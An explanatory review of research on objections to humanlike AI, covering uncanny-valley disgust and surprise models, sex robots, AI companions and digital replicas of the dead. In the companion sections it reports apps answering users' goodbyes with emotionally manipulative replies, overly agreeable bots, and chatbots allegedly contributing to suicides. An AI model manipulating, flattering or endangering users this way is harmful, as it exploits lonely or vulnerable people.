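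Another comparison in the same data is stronger evidence against the idea that eeriness is disgust. The pictures of diseased body parts, which came from a database of disgust-related images, scored about 14 points lower on the eeriness scale than healthy faces stretched out of shape on a computer. If the scale measured disgust, the diseased body parts should have scored highest.

Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Domain-general and -specific individual difference predictors of an uncanny valley*, also examined who is most sensitive, this time with pictures of androids. They gave 124 people a fuller questionnaire on disgust sensitivity, along with others on anxiety and fear of clowns. Disgust sensitivity predicted how uncanny people found distorted faces in cartoons, sketches and computer graphics, but not how they reacted to androids. Fear of clowns did predict reactions to androids. Diel and Lewis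 suggest that clowns and androids both have exaggerated human features that some people dislike.

Diel and Lewis suggest a reason why their study conflicts with MacDorman and Entezari's. They asked people how "eerie" and "strange" the pictures were, whereas the earlier study's questionnaire had an item about being "repulsive", which could have picked up disgust. So whether disgust sensitivity predicts the reaction may depend on whether researchers use a word for disgust, as it did in the dispute over modified food.

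The result for clowns is also uncertain. People who feared clowns also tended to be sensitive to disgust (a correlation of .42), so the two traits are hard to separate in a sample of this size. Fear of clowns also predicted reactions to distorted written text, which has no human features to exaggerate. Diel and Lewis tested five traits against many kinds of pictures, sounds and text, and the link between fear of clowns and reactions to androids was one of several that only just reached significance.

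To avoid questionnaires, Villacampa and colleagues used an implicit association test, in which people sort words and pictures with two keys as fast as they can. If people associate androids with disgust, they should be quicker when android faces share a key with disgust words than when they share one with fear words. The 136 Colombian students tested showed no such difference. They associated the faces only slightly more with moral disgust, measured with words such as "perversion", than with fear.

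This test can't rule out disgust, because it only compares one association with another. Students who linked androids equally strongly with disgust and fear would also show no difference. But the result makes disgust less likely to be the dominant feeling, which agrees with how Royzman's students explained "creeped out", as nervousness about a possible threat.

### Eeriness as surprise

The newest account has no place for disgust at all. Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, treat the valley as a result of surprise. In their model, an observer has expectations about how human a typical robot looks and how human a typical person looks. The less likely a figure is under those expectations, the more surprising it is and the less affinity the observer feels:

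affinity = P(robot) × ln p(appearance | robot) + P(human) × ln p(appearance | human)

P(robot) and P(human) are the probabilities the observer gives each category after seeing the figure. The two logarithms measure how well each category accounts for the figure's appearance, and a more negative number means more surprise.

Honda and colleagues' example assumes that people expect robots to vary more than humans do. On a scale of human likeness from 0 for a typical robot to 10 for a typical person, affinity in their example is −2.2 for the typical robot, −1.5 for the typical person and −3.8 for a figure at 6. The observer thinks the figure at 6 is probably a robot (62%), but it is a poor example of a robot and an even poorer example of a human. In the model, if a robot has mismatched features, such as a human appearance and machine-like movement, affinity also falls with the square of the difference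 between them.

To test the model, the researchers showed 33 adults faces that blended a robot with a person, with and without blurring. The model predicted that blurring would make people less certain of what they were seeing, and so less surprised by it. As predicted, people found the in-between faces more familiar when blurred. The model also predicted that people with only a vague idea of what robots look like would be more comfortable with in-between faces, but the experiment did not confirm this.

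Blurring a face would also hide a glassy eye or a patch of bad skin, so the disease-avoidance theory predicts a similar result. The researchers measured familiarity, not eeriness or disgust, and did not recruit anyone strongly resistant to humanoid robots. Surprise also isn't unpleasant in itself, since people enjoy conjuring tricks. The model may describe how people detect that something is wrong with a face without explaining why it bothers them.

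If surprise is the cause, though, eeriness should fade as people get used to robots. Burleigh and Schoenherr found some support for this with computer-generated creatures. They varied how often people saw each type during training, and this affected how eerie people found them later. In a 2015 experiment by Złotowski and colleagues, which Villacampa and colleagues describe, people rated a robot less eerie after meeting it several times. But an implicit test showed no such change, so they may only have become more polite about the robot. Learned disgust, however, tends to persist through many harmless encounters.

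### Does an eerie robot meet more opposition?

People seem to trust eerie robots less, at least in pictures. In a 2016 experiment by Mathur and Reichling, participants saw a robot's face and decided how much of $100 in virtual money to entrust to it. They entrusted less to faces in the uncanny valley.

Other results are mixed. Of the 53 studies in Alipour and colleagues' review, 41 tested whether the uncanny valley affected trust or something similar, such as credibility or willingness to use a robot. Seventeen found a direct effect and 24 found one that was indirect or depended on circumstances, with ten studies counted in both groups. The remaining ten found no effect. In one of these, a 2022 study by Kim, people found very realistic avatars more uncanny than cartoonish ones but trusted them just as much.

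A robot's job can affect how people react to its appearance. In a 2021 study by Jung and colleagues, 505 people saw robots that would work as either hotel receptionists or tutors. An almost human appearance reduced trust in both, but less in the tutors. Age may matter more. Tu and colleagues (2020) showed robot faces to 255 people and found the usual uncanny valley among the young and middle-aged. Participants aged 60 to 87 showed no valley. The more human a robot looked, the more they liked and trusted it. If that holds outside a questionnaire, the people most likely to need a care robot may be less bothered by its face than the relatives who choose it.

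Almost all of this evidence comes from responses to pictures and videos. In 42 of the 53 studies, participants never interacted with a robot or virtual character, and none of the 53 measured trust by what people did during a live encounter. Someone who entrusts less virtual money to a photograph might still accept a real robot's help, and someone who distrusts a robot might just not buy one.

It is also unclear whether people who find androids eerie dislike robots in general. MacDorman and Entezari found a correlation of .41 between eeriness ratings and negative attitudes to robots. Strait and colleagues used the same attitude questions, among others, and found no significant correlation between attitudes and either eeriness or the removal of pictures. With 72 participants, they would very probably have detected a correlation of .41 but could easily have missed one of .2. The difference may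 come from the material, since MacDorman and Entezari's students watched androids talk and move. Their attitude questions were also about feelings, such as whether the student would be relaxed talking to a robot, and people who find androids creepy would naturally say no.

Practical objections to a robot don't depend on its face. Suppose a care home wants to buy a robot that lifts residents out of bed and has a lifelike silicone face. One resident's daughter is afraid it will drop her mother. A nurse expects to lose her job to it, and another resident doesn't want its cameras in her bathroom. A fourth person's only complaint is that the face is horrible. The manufacturer could satisfy the fourth person with a plain plastic head, but the other three would still have the same objections.

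Opposition of this kind clearly exists without eeriness. Most of Eriksson and colleagues' participants thought an empty self-driving car was risky but not unnatural, and they still tended to find it unacceptable. Friis and Riley's participants read job descriptions and saw no robots, but they still put childcare near the top of the list of work that machines should not do. Some may have imagined a lifelike robot nanny, but a creepy face can't be the main reason people object to automating jobs that software could do without a face, such as marriage counselling.

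None of these experiments links eeriness to views on policy. The studies that Alipour and colleagues reviewed measured trust, competence, credibility and intentions to use or buy, but not support for a ban or a safety rule. People who shudder at an android may want it kept out of care homes, or may only want to avoid looking at it. A researcher could test this by showing people the lifting robot with either the silicone face or the plastic one, and with either a good or a bad safety record. Participants would rate their disgust and the robot's eeriness separately, then say whether the law should let care homes use it.

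## What do people object to in AI companions and sex robots?

People can recoil from a robot's face before it does anything, but they also object to sex robots and AI companions because of how people use them. Psychologists have measured disgust at sex robots, and part of it seems to be directed at paid sex, or at the person using the robot, rather than at the machine. There is less evidence of disgust at AI companions. People who dislike them mostly say that they harm users and that a program can't return affection.

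### A brothel in 2035

Koverola, Drosinou and colleagues (2020), in *Moral psychology of sex robots*, asked visitors to two Helsinki libraries to read a short story set in 2035, in which someone on a work trip visits a legal brothel. Depending on the version, a sign outside says either that customers can't tell the robots from real people or that all the workers are human. The client is married in some versions and single in others. The story ends with the payment and leaves out the sex. Each participant read one version, then rated statements about the client's actions, the purchase and the client's character from 1 to 7.

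In both the first experiment (172 participants) and the second (260), people condemned clients of robots less than clients of human sex workers. The table shows average condemnation in the second experiment, giving women's and men's answers equal weight.

| Client and worker | Client's actions | Buying the service | Client's character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married client, human worker | 3.93 | 4.38 | 4.50 |
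| Married client, robot | 3.11 | 3.37 | 3.67 |
| Single client, human worker | 2.67 | 3.54 | 3.31 |
| Single client, robot | 2.46 | 3.24 | 3.20 |

Choosing a robot over a human reduced condemnation much more when the client was married. Even so, participants condemned a married client who chose a robot more than a single client who chose a human. They seem to have cared at least as much about whether the client was married as about whether the client chose a robot. Koverola and colleagues conclude that people are unsure whether sex with a robot counts as infidelity.

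Participants in the second experiment also completed the standard questionnaire on pathogen, sexual and moral disgust. Those who scored one point higher on sexual disgust (for example, at overhearing strangers having sex) condemned the client's actions about half a point more. Those who scored one point higher on concern for purity showed a similar increase. Both results held whether the worker was a robot or a human. Pathogen disgust (for example, at stepping in dog mess) predicted condemnation only when a married client chose a human.

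The simplest explanation is that people who find this kind of sex distasteful dislike a brothel whether humans or robots work there. Participants judged the robot versions less harshly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the robots themselves had repelled them. In the first experiment, concern for purity seemed to predict disapproval of buying sex more strongly when the worker was a robot, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the second experiment.

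The result for pathogen disgust is harder to explain. Koverola and colleagues suggest that people associate sex work with disease and robots with cleanliness, but they admit this doesn't explain why the client's marriage mattered. The result could also be due to chance, because it came from an exploratory analysis that tested several kinds of disgust against several ratings.

Neither experiment shows whether perceived harm explained the disgust, as Gray and Schein would expect. The questionnaire measured how much harm matters to people when they judge right and wrong, not whether they expected this brothel to hurt anyone. In the first experiment, concern about harm predicted condemnation of the client's actions somewhat more strongly than concern about purity did (.43 against .25). In the second, only concern about purity predicted condemnation.

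Koverola and colleagues warn that most of their results don't extend to a companion robot in private use. Someone who objects to the brothel in their story may be objecting to prostitution, which isn't involved when a man lives with a robot he owns. The story's robots also look exactly like people, so they lack the almost-human appearance that makes androids eerie. The story presents a single paid hour with a machine that isn't conscious, whereas people who worry about companions often worry about an attachment that lasts for years.

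### Disgust at the person who uses it

*Researchers find reverse sexual double standard in sextech use* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Madison Williams, Gabriella Petruzzello and Lucia O'Sullivan that measured disgust more directly. They asked 371 adults how disgusting they found a man or a woman who used a sex toy, exchanged sexual messages with a chatbot, or had sex with a robot. Ratings were lowest for sex toys, higher for chatbots and highest for robots, but the averages were around or below the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

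Fear of infection can't explain this order, because participants found a chatbot more disgusting than a sex toy, even though only the toy touches the body. They may have disliked technology that seems more human or more like a replacement for a partner.

Participants were also more disgusted by men than by women who did the same thing, and the gap was widest for sex toys. So part of their disgust must have been at the user. Williams and colleagues point to the traditional expectation that men should be able to find partners, which makes a man with a sex toy look like a failure. That reaction sounds more like contempt than like disgust at spoiled food. Participants could rate only disgust, so they may have used the scale to express contempt or disapproval, as people seem to have done with modified food.

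These ratings are moderate, but 97% of Eriksson and colleagues' participants called romance with a robot unnatural. Many people may find such a relationship unnatural without feeling strongly disgusted by it.

### The Campaign Against Sex Robots

The best-known campaign against sex robots argues that they will harm women. Kathleen Richardson, then at De Montfort University in Leicester, proposed the campaign in a 2015 position paper, *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'*. It responds to David Levy, who had predicted in a book that humans and robots would have love and sex, and had compared buying a sex robot to paying a prostitute.

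Richardson objects to modelling sex robots on prostitution, arguing that buyers there pursue their own wishes without considering the seller's feelings, and so learn to treat a person as a thing. A robot built on that model has no feelings to consider, and Richardson expects such robots to reinforce this attitude and add to the inequality between men and women in the sex industry.

Levy suggested that robots might reduce prostitution. Richardson replies that dolls and vibrators have not done so, and that new technology has helped the sex industry to grow. Richardson notes that the share of men who reported ever having paid for sex rose from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000, and links the growth of prostitution to the internet.

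These figures are weak evidence about robots because much else changed in those ten years, and prostitution might have grown even faster without artificial substitutes. To test the argument, researchers could follow men who buy sex robots and similar men who don't, and compare how often they pay for sex and how they treat women. If the owners paid for sex less often and treated women no worse, Richardson's prediction would be wrong.

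Evidence that sex robots cause no harm might not end the objection to them. Richardson calls the extension of prostitution to machines "neither ethical, nor is it safe", and only the claim about safety depends on the robots' effects. The Campaign Against Sex Robots, in *our story* on its website, describes its aim as defending "the dignity and humanity of women and girls". A woman could object on principle to a company selling an obedient copy of a woman because she finds it degrading, even if no buyer ever mistreated anyone. *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, a chapter in reply, calls the campaign's aims unclear and its main ethical objections unpersuasive.

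Koverola and colleagues speculate that people who campaign against sex robots may be especially sensitive to purity, though people can accept Richardson's argument without feeling disgust. They also note that the campaign went viral within weeks, whereas the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots spent years building support. Disgust might explain some of that speed, but so might newspapers' interest in stories about sex.

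Harm and disgust are easier to tell apart in objections to childlike sex robots. Richardson mentions that the roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed these robots as a possible treatment for paedophilia. Someone who opposed them only because they might encourage abuse should accept them if good trials showed that they prevented it. Many people would probably still object, out of revulsion or because they believe nobody should make such a thing.

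### Why people don't want an AI companion

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend on the definition. In Pew Research Center surveys, 4% of American adults reported using chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support, according to The Next Web (2026). Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts the figure at 27% of adult internet users, but it includes people who asked a chatbot for personal advice or used one for amusement. Of these users, 9% had used AI for romantic chat, or about 2% of adult internet users. One person counted as a companion user in the survey called the idea of AI being "anything personal" abhorrent.

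The psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues ran three studies on why most people resist AI companions (summary reproduced in Ethical Psychology, *Why Most Resist AI Companions*, 2025). People thought an AI companion would be more available and less judgemental than a human one, but they did not consider the relationship "true", because they believed AI can't understand or feel emotion and so can't care about them in return.

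In the third study, participants who tried an AI companion became more willing to accept it because they thought better of its abilities, but they were no more likely to think it could offer a true relationship. The objection that it can't offer one is distinct from both disgust and an expectation of harm. It resembles the Catholic's view that a machine can't hear confession, since better performance doesn't supply what is missing. But the studies were about whether people would use a companion themselves, and someone who doesn't want one may not want to stop others from using one.

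The philosophers Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that friendship requires the user to care about the friend's good for its own sake, and they think it makes no sense to care about an AI agent in that way. This is in addition to the problem that AI can't care about its user. If they are right, people who say they love their chatbots are mistaken about what they are doing, even if it makes them happy.

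Some people don't accept human relationships as the standard for judging intimacy with AI. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube comments, found that commenters disagreed most fiercely about whether such intimacy is real. Several pointed out that human relationships are often dishonest and cold too.

Critics of AI romance also warn of damage to society. The Institute for Family Studies' *AI lovers are coming but we don't have to accept them* argues that a nation whose people live with machines is wasting its potential, because love between humans leads to families and children. Part of this claim is a prediction that researchers could test. PsyPost's *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* describes a study in which some people with idealized views of virtual romance were less inclined to marry, but those who felt happy and competent with a virtual partner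 had more positive views of marriage. Neither result shows whether participants went on to marry.

For people who already have a partner, AI romance raises the question of infidelity. Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* found that 13% of the dating, engaged and married young adults it surveyed often took part in romantic or sexual roleplay with an AI companion. In Reddit posts analysed in *Technically Love* (2026), some users themselves ask whether an AI relationship is cheating, and others ask whether a user can abuse a bot.

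### Children, deception and profit

Many people who would let adults use AI companions object to them for children. *Americans want AI safeguards by a 9-to-1 margin* reports a survey of 2,000 Americans of voting age by the Institute for Family Studies and the polling firm YouGov. Respondents overwhelmingly wanted to bar technology companies from offering minors chatbots that engage in sexual conversations, including 93% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris and 96% of those who had voted for Donald Trump.

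We can learn little about motive from such a large majority. A parent might oppose these chatbots because they could harm a child, because the idea is sickening, or because a child can't consent. Most parents probably have all three reasons, and they can answer the question without choosing between them. Because the poll was about sexual conversations, it also doesn't show how many people would forbid a 15-year-old to have an AI friend.

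*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the non-profit Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. It also cites a report that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" interactions with children.

Some critics object that companions deceive users by pretending to care. Many users know they are talking to software. One user in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey remarked that AI doesn't care about its users but is good at making them feel that it does. Yet 36% of the users surveyed agreed that AI "cares about my well-being", though some may have meant only that the program behaves as if it cares. A clearer warning might help those who believe it literally, but it wouldn't satisfy critics who think a machine should not imitate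 affection at all.

Other critics blame the companies. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) accept that companions may help lonely people at low cost, but accuse the companies of exploiting loneliness and turning intimacy into a commodity. De Freitas and two colleagues found, for example, that when users said goodbye, many companion apps tried to keep them with emotionally manipulative replies. These replies sometimes increased activity after the goodbye as much as 14-fold, according to the Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'*.

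That shows manipulation can hold people's attention, but not that it makes them worse off, since a user might stay for a few minutes to argue or be polite. A company could also remove the manipulative replies and keep the companion. If critics then dropped their objection, it was about manipulation. If they still thought it wrong to charge a lonely person for affection, their objection would be closer to the one many people have to selling organs.

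### Stigma and secrecy

People who use AI companions often feel that others look down on them. A young adult interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) had read comments saying that people turn to AI because nobody loves them, and began to wonder whether the relationship was okay. Another thought the worst part of having an AI partner was that "you can't tell anyone." Shame was also prominent in the interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025).

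These accounts describe mockery and pity more than nausea. The YouTube study found commenters calling users delusional or creepy. "Delusional" is a judgement about someone's mind, and "creepy" could mean fear or disgust, so neither word shows clearly what the commenters felt. In *Understanding AI Stigma*, Goh, Yap and Hartanto (2026) developed a 12-item scale of stigma towards AI users with 1,426 people in the United States and Singapore. Stigma was correlated with anxiety about AI and fear of technology, among other things. But the scale covers people who use AI for any purpose, so it may include attitudes unrelated to romance, such as thinking a colleague who writes emails with AI is lazy.

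Some people disapprove of behaviour they can see in a friend or relative. A participant in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) said that family and friends complained about the time spent with chatbots, which sounds like an objection based on harm. But the same study suggests that fear of stigma can make users reach out to other people less, so disapproval may cause some of the isolation that critics attribute to the companion.

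### Do companions make people lonelier?

In Pew's June 2026 survey, 39% of US adults thought chatbots did more to hurt people who used them for loneliness, and 19% thought they did more to help (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). Another 14% chose neither, and 27% weren't sure.

Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group, with 49% expecting harm and 23% expecting help. Among those aged 65 and over, 32% expected harm and 40% weren't sure. Adults under 30, like other younger adults, also use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain why people expect harm. Asian Americans were an exception, as more of them expected help (37%) than harm (25%).

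People's own experiences seem milder. In a survey of 496 Americans, Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) found that 10% felt less lonely because of chatbots, 5% felt lonelier, 45% noticed no change and 40% had never used one. Among those who had, about one in six felt less lonely and one in twelve felt lonelier. Only about 25 people felt lonelier, however, and most chatbot users aren't looking for company.

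The Imagining the Digital Future Center polled 1,000 people it classed as companion users in May 2026. After talking to AI, 77% often or sometimes felt better and 16% felt worse. Only 7% said it at times made them feel lonely, and 6% said it at times discouraged them from talking to other people. A larger share, 35%, said their bot at times agreed with them too much. Yet a majority of these users expected AI to increase loneliness in society. They may have noticed an effect on other people that they don't see in themselves, or they may share the public's assumption.

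Self-reports can't settle whether AI companions make people more or less lonely. Lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion, so a higher rate of loneliness among users doesn't show that companions caused it. Feeling better after a chat also doesn't show that a person is less lonely a year later. Surveys of current users may also miss people who gave up on companions because of bad experiences.

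In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI. They conclude that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in, and so helps some and harms others. The study can't show how common each outcome is, because it covered only 30 volunteers who were still in such relationships. But if they are right, an average effect close to zero could hide serious harm to a minority.

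*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* found that some people used companions to rehearse conversations and became more confident with other people, while some withdrew. One participant said that the companion had advised looking for more people, "but then there was no one with me." In *Digital Companionship*, most users treated chatbots as an addition to their human relationships, not a replacement.

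Users' dependence on a companion is easier to see when they lose it. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion app with more than ten million registered users, suddenly removed erotic roleplay. Pang and colleagues recount that moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted suicide hotlines as users described grief like that of losing a human partner. The backlash helped persuade the company to restore the feature for existing users. The episode shows that some people had become deeply attached, but the immediate cause of their distress was losing the companion, so a ban could hurt the same people.

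There is little long-term evidence on whether people become dependent on AI companions. The study that followed 114 people for over a year found that their dependence on AI rose slightly, but it covered AI in general rather than companions. A stronger study would randomly give some people a companion app and compare them with people who didn't get one. Even then, researchers couldn't make participants form a romantic attachment, and the people most at risk may be those who choose a companion for themselves.

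### The deaths and Character.AI

The most serious harm that critics attribute to AI companions is suicide. Pang and colleagues report that a Belgian man killed himself in March 2023 after six weeks of growing dependence on a chatbot on the Chai platform. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of romantic conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his family sued the company in October 2024.

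Character.AI lets people create characters and talk to them. It drew more than 20 million visits in the month of the lawsuit, and its users reportedly averaged over an hour a day on it. Other families also sued over the deaths of minors. In late 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters.

Pang and colleagues describe the severe consequences of such relationships as "proven", but Knox and colleagues write more cautiously of suicides "allegedly caused in part" by them. That caution is reasonable because a lawsuit is an accusation, and among tens of millions of users some would have killed themselves without a chatbot. We can't tell from these cases whether companions raise or lower the overall suicide rate, and Pang and colleagues cite research in which companions reduced suicidal thoughts.

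A single case can still show that a product is dangerous. If a chatbot encourages a child's suicide plan, the company should fix it even without national data on how often this happens. Privacy may draw people in crisis to AI, and they may find relief in talking, but no one is there to intervene. One user told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that AI was a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action".

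### Which objections could evidence answer?

Better studies could test the fear that companions isolate adults. They would need to follow users for years, measure how much time those users spend with other people, and report how many got worse as well as the average outcome. Researchers would also have to agree on a comparison. Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if its users are worse off than they would be without it or with a more responsibly designed one. By the second standard, a companion could relieve someone's loneliness and still do harm, so a study showing that users were better off than non-users would not rule out harm.

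Evidence about children will be harder to get. No ethics board would let researchers randomly assign 13-year-olds to a sexual chatbot, so lawmakers writing rules for companion chatbots have to rely on individual cases, surveys and caution.

Data about well-being can answer only some objections to infidelity with a chatbot. Suppose a woman discovers that her husband exchanges sexual messages with a chatbot every night. He shows her a good study in which couples like them were as happy as other couples and stayed together as often. If she was afraid he would leave her, this might reassure her. If she thinks he broke a promise, the study is irrelevant, although agreeing on what counts as cheating might help. If the messages disgust her, neither may change how she feels.

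The objection that AI can't love anyone back depends on whether the AI has feelings, not on whether its users are happy. Proof that a companion has feelings would undermine this objection but raise a new one, because its owner could no longer assume that it consents.

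## What do people object to in digital replicas of the dead?

A digital replica imitates a real person who may never have agreed to it, unlike an AI companion with an invented personality. In an American survey experiment, most people's opinion of a replica depended on whether the dead woman it imitated had consented. Some people find replicas revolting, but there is hardly any evidence on how many. Others expect replicas to harm the bereaved, and even people who enjoy talking to one often share this fear. Little is known about what happens after months of use.

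### Private, public and political replicas

Private replicas are made for the bereaved. Joshua Barbeau used a website called Project December to imitate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, eight years after she died. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) reports that the chats gave him comfort and a sense of farewell. OpenAI, whose language model the website used, later suspended its access, citing concerns about bots that mimic real people without their consent. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) found no public record that Pereira had agreed to be imitated. Michael Bommer helped to build his own replica after a terminal cancer diagnosis, recording 300 phrases so that a company called Eternos could copy his voice, but his wife wasn't sure she would use it.

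Public replicas reach people who never asked for them. In March 2024, videos of a digital replica of the dead Chinese singer Qiao Renliang greeting his fans spread on short-video platforms. His father said nobody had consulted the family and asked for the videos to be removed. His parents also said the videos "exposed scars", so they objected to the pain the videos caused them as well as to the lack of permission.

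Other replicas take part in public affairs. In 2025, an Arizona court watched a video in which an avatar of Christopher Pelkey, who had died in a road-rage incident, spoke words of forgiveness to his killer. His family made it for the sentencing because they wanted him to speak for himself, and the judge said he "loved that AI". *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) describes a Harvard panel on such replicas that Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, later joined. Also in 2025, the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed a replica of Joaquin Oliver, a student who died in the 2018 Parkland school shooting. Oliver's parents created it as part of their campaign for gun control, though at first they used it privately to hear his voice again.

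People can object to the Pelkey video and the Oliver interview without feeling disgust. Pelkey can't have approved a statement about his own death, and many people think only the victim can forgive a crime. A lawyer might worry that such videos will sway judges in either direction. Some viewers of the interview may have disliked its politics, and might have objected less if the replica had opposed gun control.

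Neuroscience News' *AI Rebirth* summarizes research by Divon and Pentzold, who distinguish much the same three uses. They call what the replicas do "spectral labor" because the living compel the dead to work for them. This objection is about dignity, so evidence that audiences benefit would not answer it.

### How much does consent matter?

In August 2023, 222 American adults read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends consider using a service to recreate her as a "virtual android" that would imitate how she thought and looked. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable this would be, first without knowing what Catherine would have wanted, then on the assumption that her parents agreed. Later, about half, chosen at random, learned that Catherine had agreed to a replica while alive, and the others learned that she had refused.

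| What participants knew | Unacceptable | Neither | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes were unknown | 76.6% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Her wishes were unknown, but her parents agreed | 56.8% | 16.2% | 27.0% |
| Catherine had agreed | 25.4% | 16.7% | 57.9% |
| Catherine had refused | 88.9% | 8.3% | 2.8% |

Catherine's consent would not make the replica safer for her friends, who could become dependent on it either way, or change how it looked or sounded. The gap between 58% and 3% therefore suggests that many people objected to a wrong done to Catherine herself. This objection is principled, like the one from the widower's son, whose mother never agreed to her replica.

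Gray and Schein might reply that people see Catherine as a victim and so perceive harm. Some participants may also have felt disgust at friends who would ignore a dead woman's wishes. The experiment can't rule out either explanation, because nobody asked participants what they felt or whom they thought the replica would hurt.

The survey's wording may have exaggerated the effect of consent. The first two questions included an instruction to consider "major concerns such as ethics and privacy", which probably drew attention to permission. The final question omitted it, so some participants might have become more accepting even without learning Catherine's wishes. That can't explain the gap between the two final groups, because both answered the same question. But participants had already thought about a replica made without her consent, so learning that she had agreed may have relieved them.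 Eriksson and colleagues' participants, who made no such comparison, disapproved even of replicas that people make of themselves.

A quarter of those who learned that Catherine had agreed still called the replica unacceptable. They may have felt disgust, feared for her friends, or believed that people should accept death as final, and the survey can't distinguish these reasons. Participants also said how important religion was to them, but their answers had almost no connection with how acceptable they found the replica at first.

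Catherine's own consent made much more difference than her parents' consent. Most people seem to have thought that the decision belonged to her. If they had mainly worried about upsetting her family, her parents' agreement should have reassured them more. In *Family and Individual Consent in an AI-Generated Deleb Ad*, Greiffo studied adverts featuring AI versions of dead celebrities in the United States and Brazil. Among Americans, the celebrity's own consent was associated with greater cultural acceptance, while the family's consent made no significant difference.

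When participants imagined themselves as Catherine, 59% opposed a replica of themselves and 28% agreed to one. Only 17% would have agreed when they imagined themselves as her parents. If people actually made these choices, a rule requiring consent would satisfy the son but leave most of the dead without replicas.

### Objections in other countries

Lu, Yang and colleagues interviewed 25 university-educated adults in Guangdong, China, for *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (2026). Most had lost someone, but they did not need to have used a griefbot to take part. Participants cared about consent, and one suggested that people decide while still healthy whether they want a replica. Others worried about dependence, fraud and the misuse of personal data.

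Some objections would remain even with consent and good data protection. One teacher asked what the point was of bringing back people who are gone. A young doctor said a replica that differed greatly from his memories would seem ridiculous, because it would remind him that it wasn't really the person. Making the replica more accurate might satisfy the doctor but not the teacher.

None of the objections that Lu and colleagues quote mentions disgust. The teacher's objection comes closest, but it sounds more like a judgement that the practice is unnatural. She also expected other people to think it "bizarre or crazy" if a bereaved parent talked about going home to be with their child. However, the interviewers didn't ask about disgust, and people may be reluctant to admit to it when discussing someone else's grief. The participants wanted limits more than a ban. One participant thought that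 people should use a replica less over time and then stop.

In Japanese surveys between 2021 and 2023, only 1.3% to 6.6% of respondents were willing to interact with an AI recreation of a dead person. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 people in Japan, 30% to 40% were receptive to AI images and videos of the dead, but fewer were receptive to chatting with them. This suggests that many people accept looking at a replica but not talking with it. The higher percentages in 2025 don't show that people have become more willing to talk to a dead parent, because that survey included historical figures and distant ancestors.

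*Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (2026), a survey of 1,001 people from six communities in Dubai, also found less support for digital immortality than for other uses of avatars. The researchers suspect that ethical, philosophical and possibly religious concerns explain this. *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality* (2025) found that young Chinese people had mixed feelings about digital immortality but reacted more negatively to physical immortality. The study classified reactions as negative, neutral or positive, and counted disgust, fear and sadness all as negative.

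### Sixteen volunteers

For *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), Manning, Sullivan and colleagues let 16 bereaved people chat with replicas of someone they had lost. Manning had expected the experience to feel creepy, but he told CU Boulder in *If you could chat with an AI ghost* that he was "completely wrong" and that people thought it was amazing. One participant said of her dead grandmother, "I can see her. I can feel her."

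Each participant first described the dead person, then exchanged text messages with two replicas for about 20 minutes each. One spoke as the dead person, and the other spoke about them in the third person. A researcher generated the replies with the language model GPT-4, checked them and pasted them into the chat, which took over a minute each time. Participants generally found the first-person replica more vivid and believable. Some also treated the third-person replica as the dead person, calling it "grandma" or "grandpa" although it had introduced itself as speaking about their relative.

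The result shows that replicas don't disgust everyone, but not how common disgust is. Manning and colleagues recruited only people who were willing to talk to an AI version of someone they had lost, so the widower's sister would never have signed up. Participants also saw only text, with no cloned voice or moving face, so the study couldn't test whether a lifelike replica feels eerie in the way androids do, or reminds people of death more than a photograph does.

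Sixteen people is also too few for a firm conclusion about other willing users. All 16 said they would use the technology again, but even if one in six such volunteers would refuse, a sample that size would contain no refusals about 5% of the time. Ten of the 16 chose a grandparent, none chose a partner or a child, and only two had lost the person within the past year. A widow who talks every night to a copy of her husband might react very differently from someone who spends an hour with a grandfather who died ten years ago.

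Some of the volunteers did feel uneasy. One preferred the third-person version because it "felt less like impersonating", and called the other "almost too real". Another man found the third-person version uncomfortable because it was like a stranger turning up to represent his grandfather. A third nearly ended the session when his stepfather's replica called him "champ", a word his stepfather would never have used. None of this sounds much like disgust, and the first and third volunteers had opposite complaints about how convincing the replica was.

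### "Nasty as hell"

*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) includes a clearer example of revulsion, from Reddit discussions of the companion app Character.AI. The researchers used a language model to help sort 22,374 posts by topic and found 235 about bots of dead people or pets. Users who made such bots mainly wanted comfort. One who had recreated a late girlfriend felt numb, but found comfort in being able to pretend she was still there. Another compared the practice to talking at a grave. But one person called it "nasty as hell" to make a robot of a dead person, especially a child.

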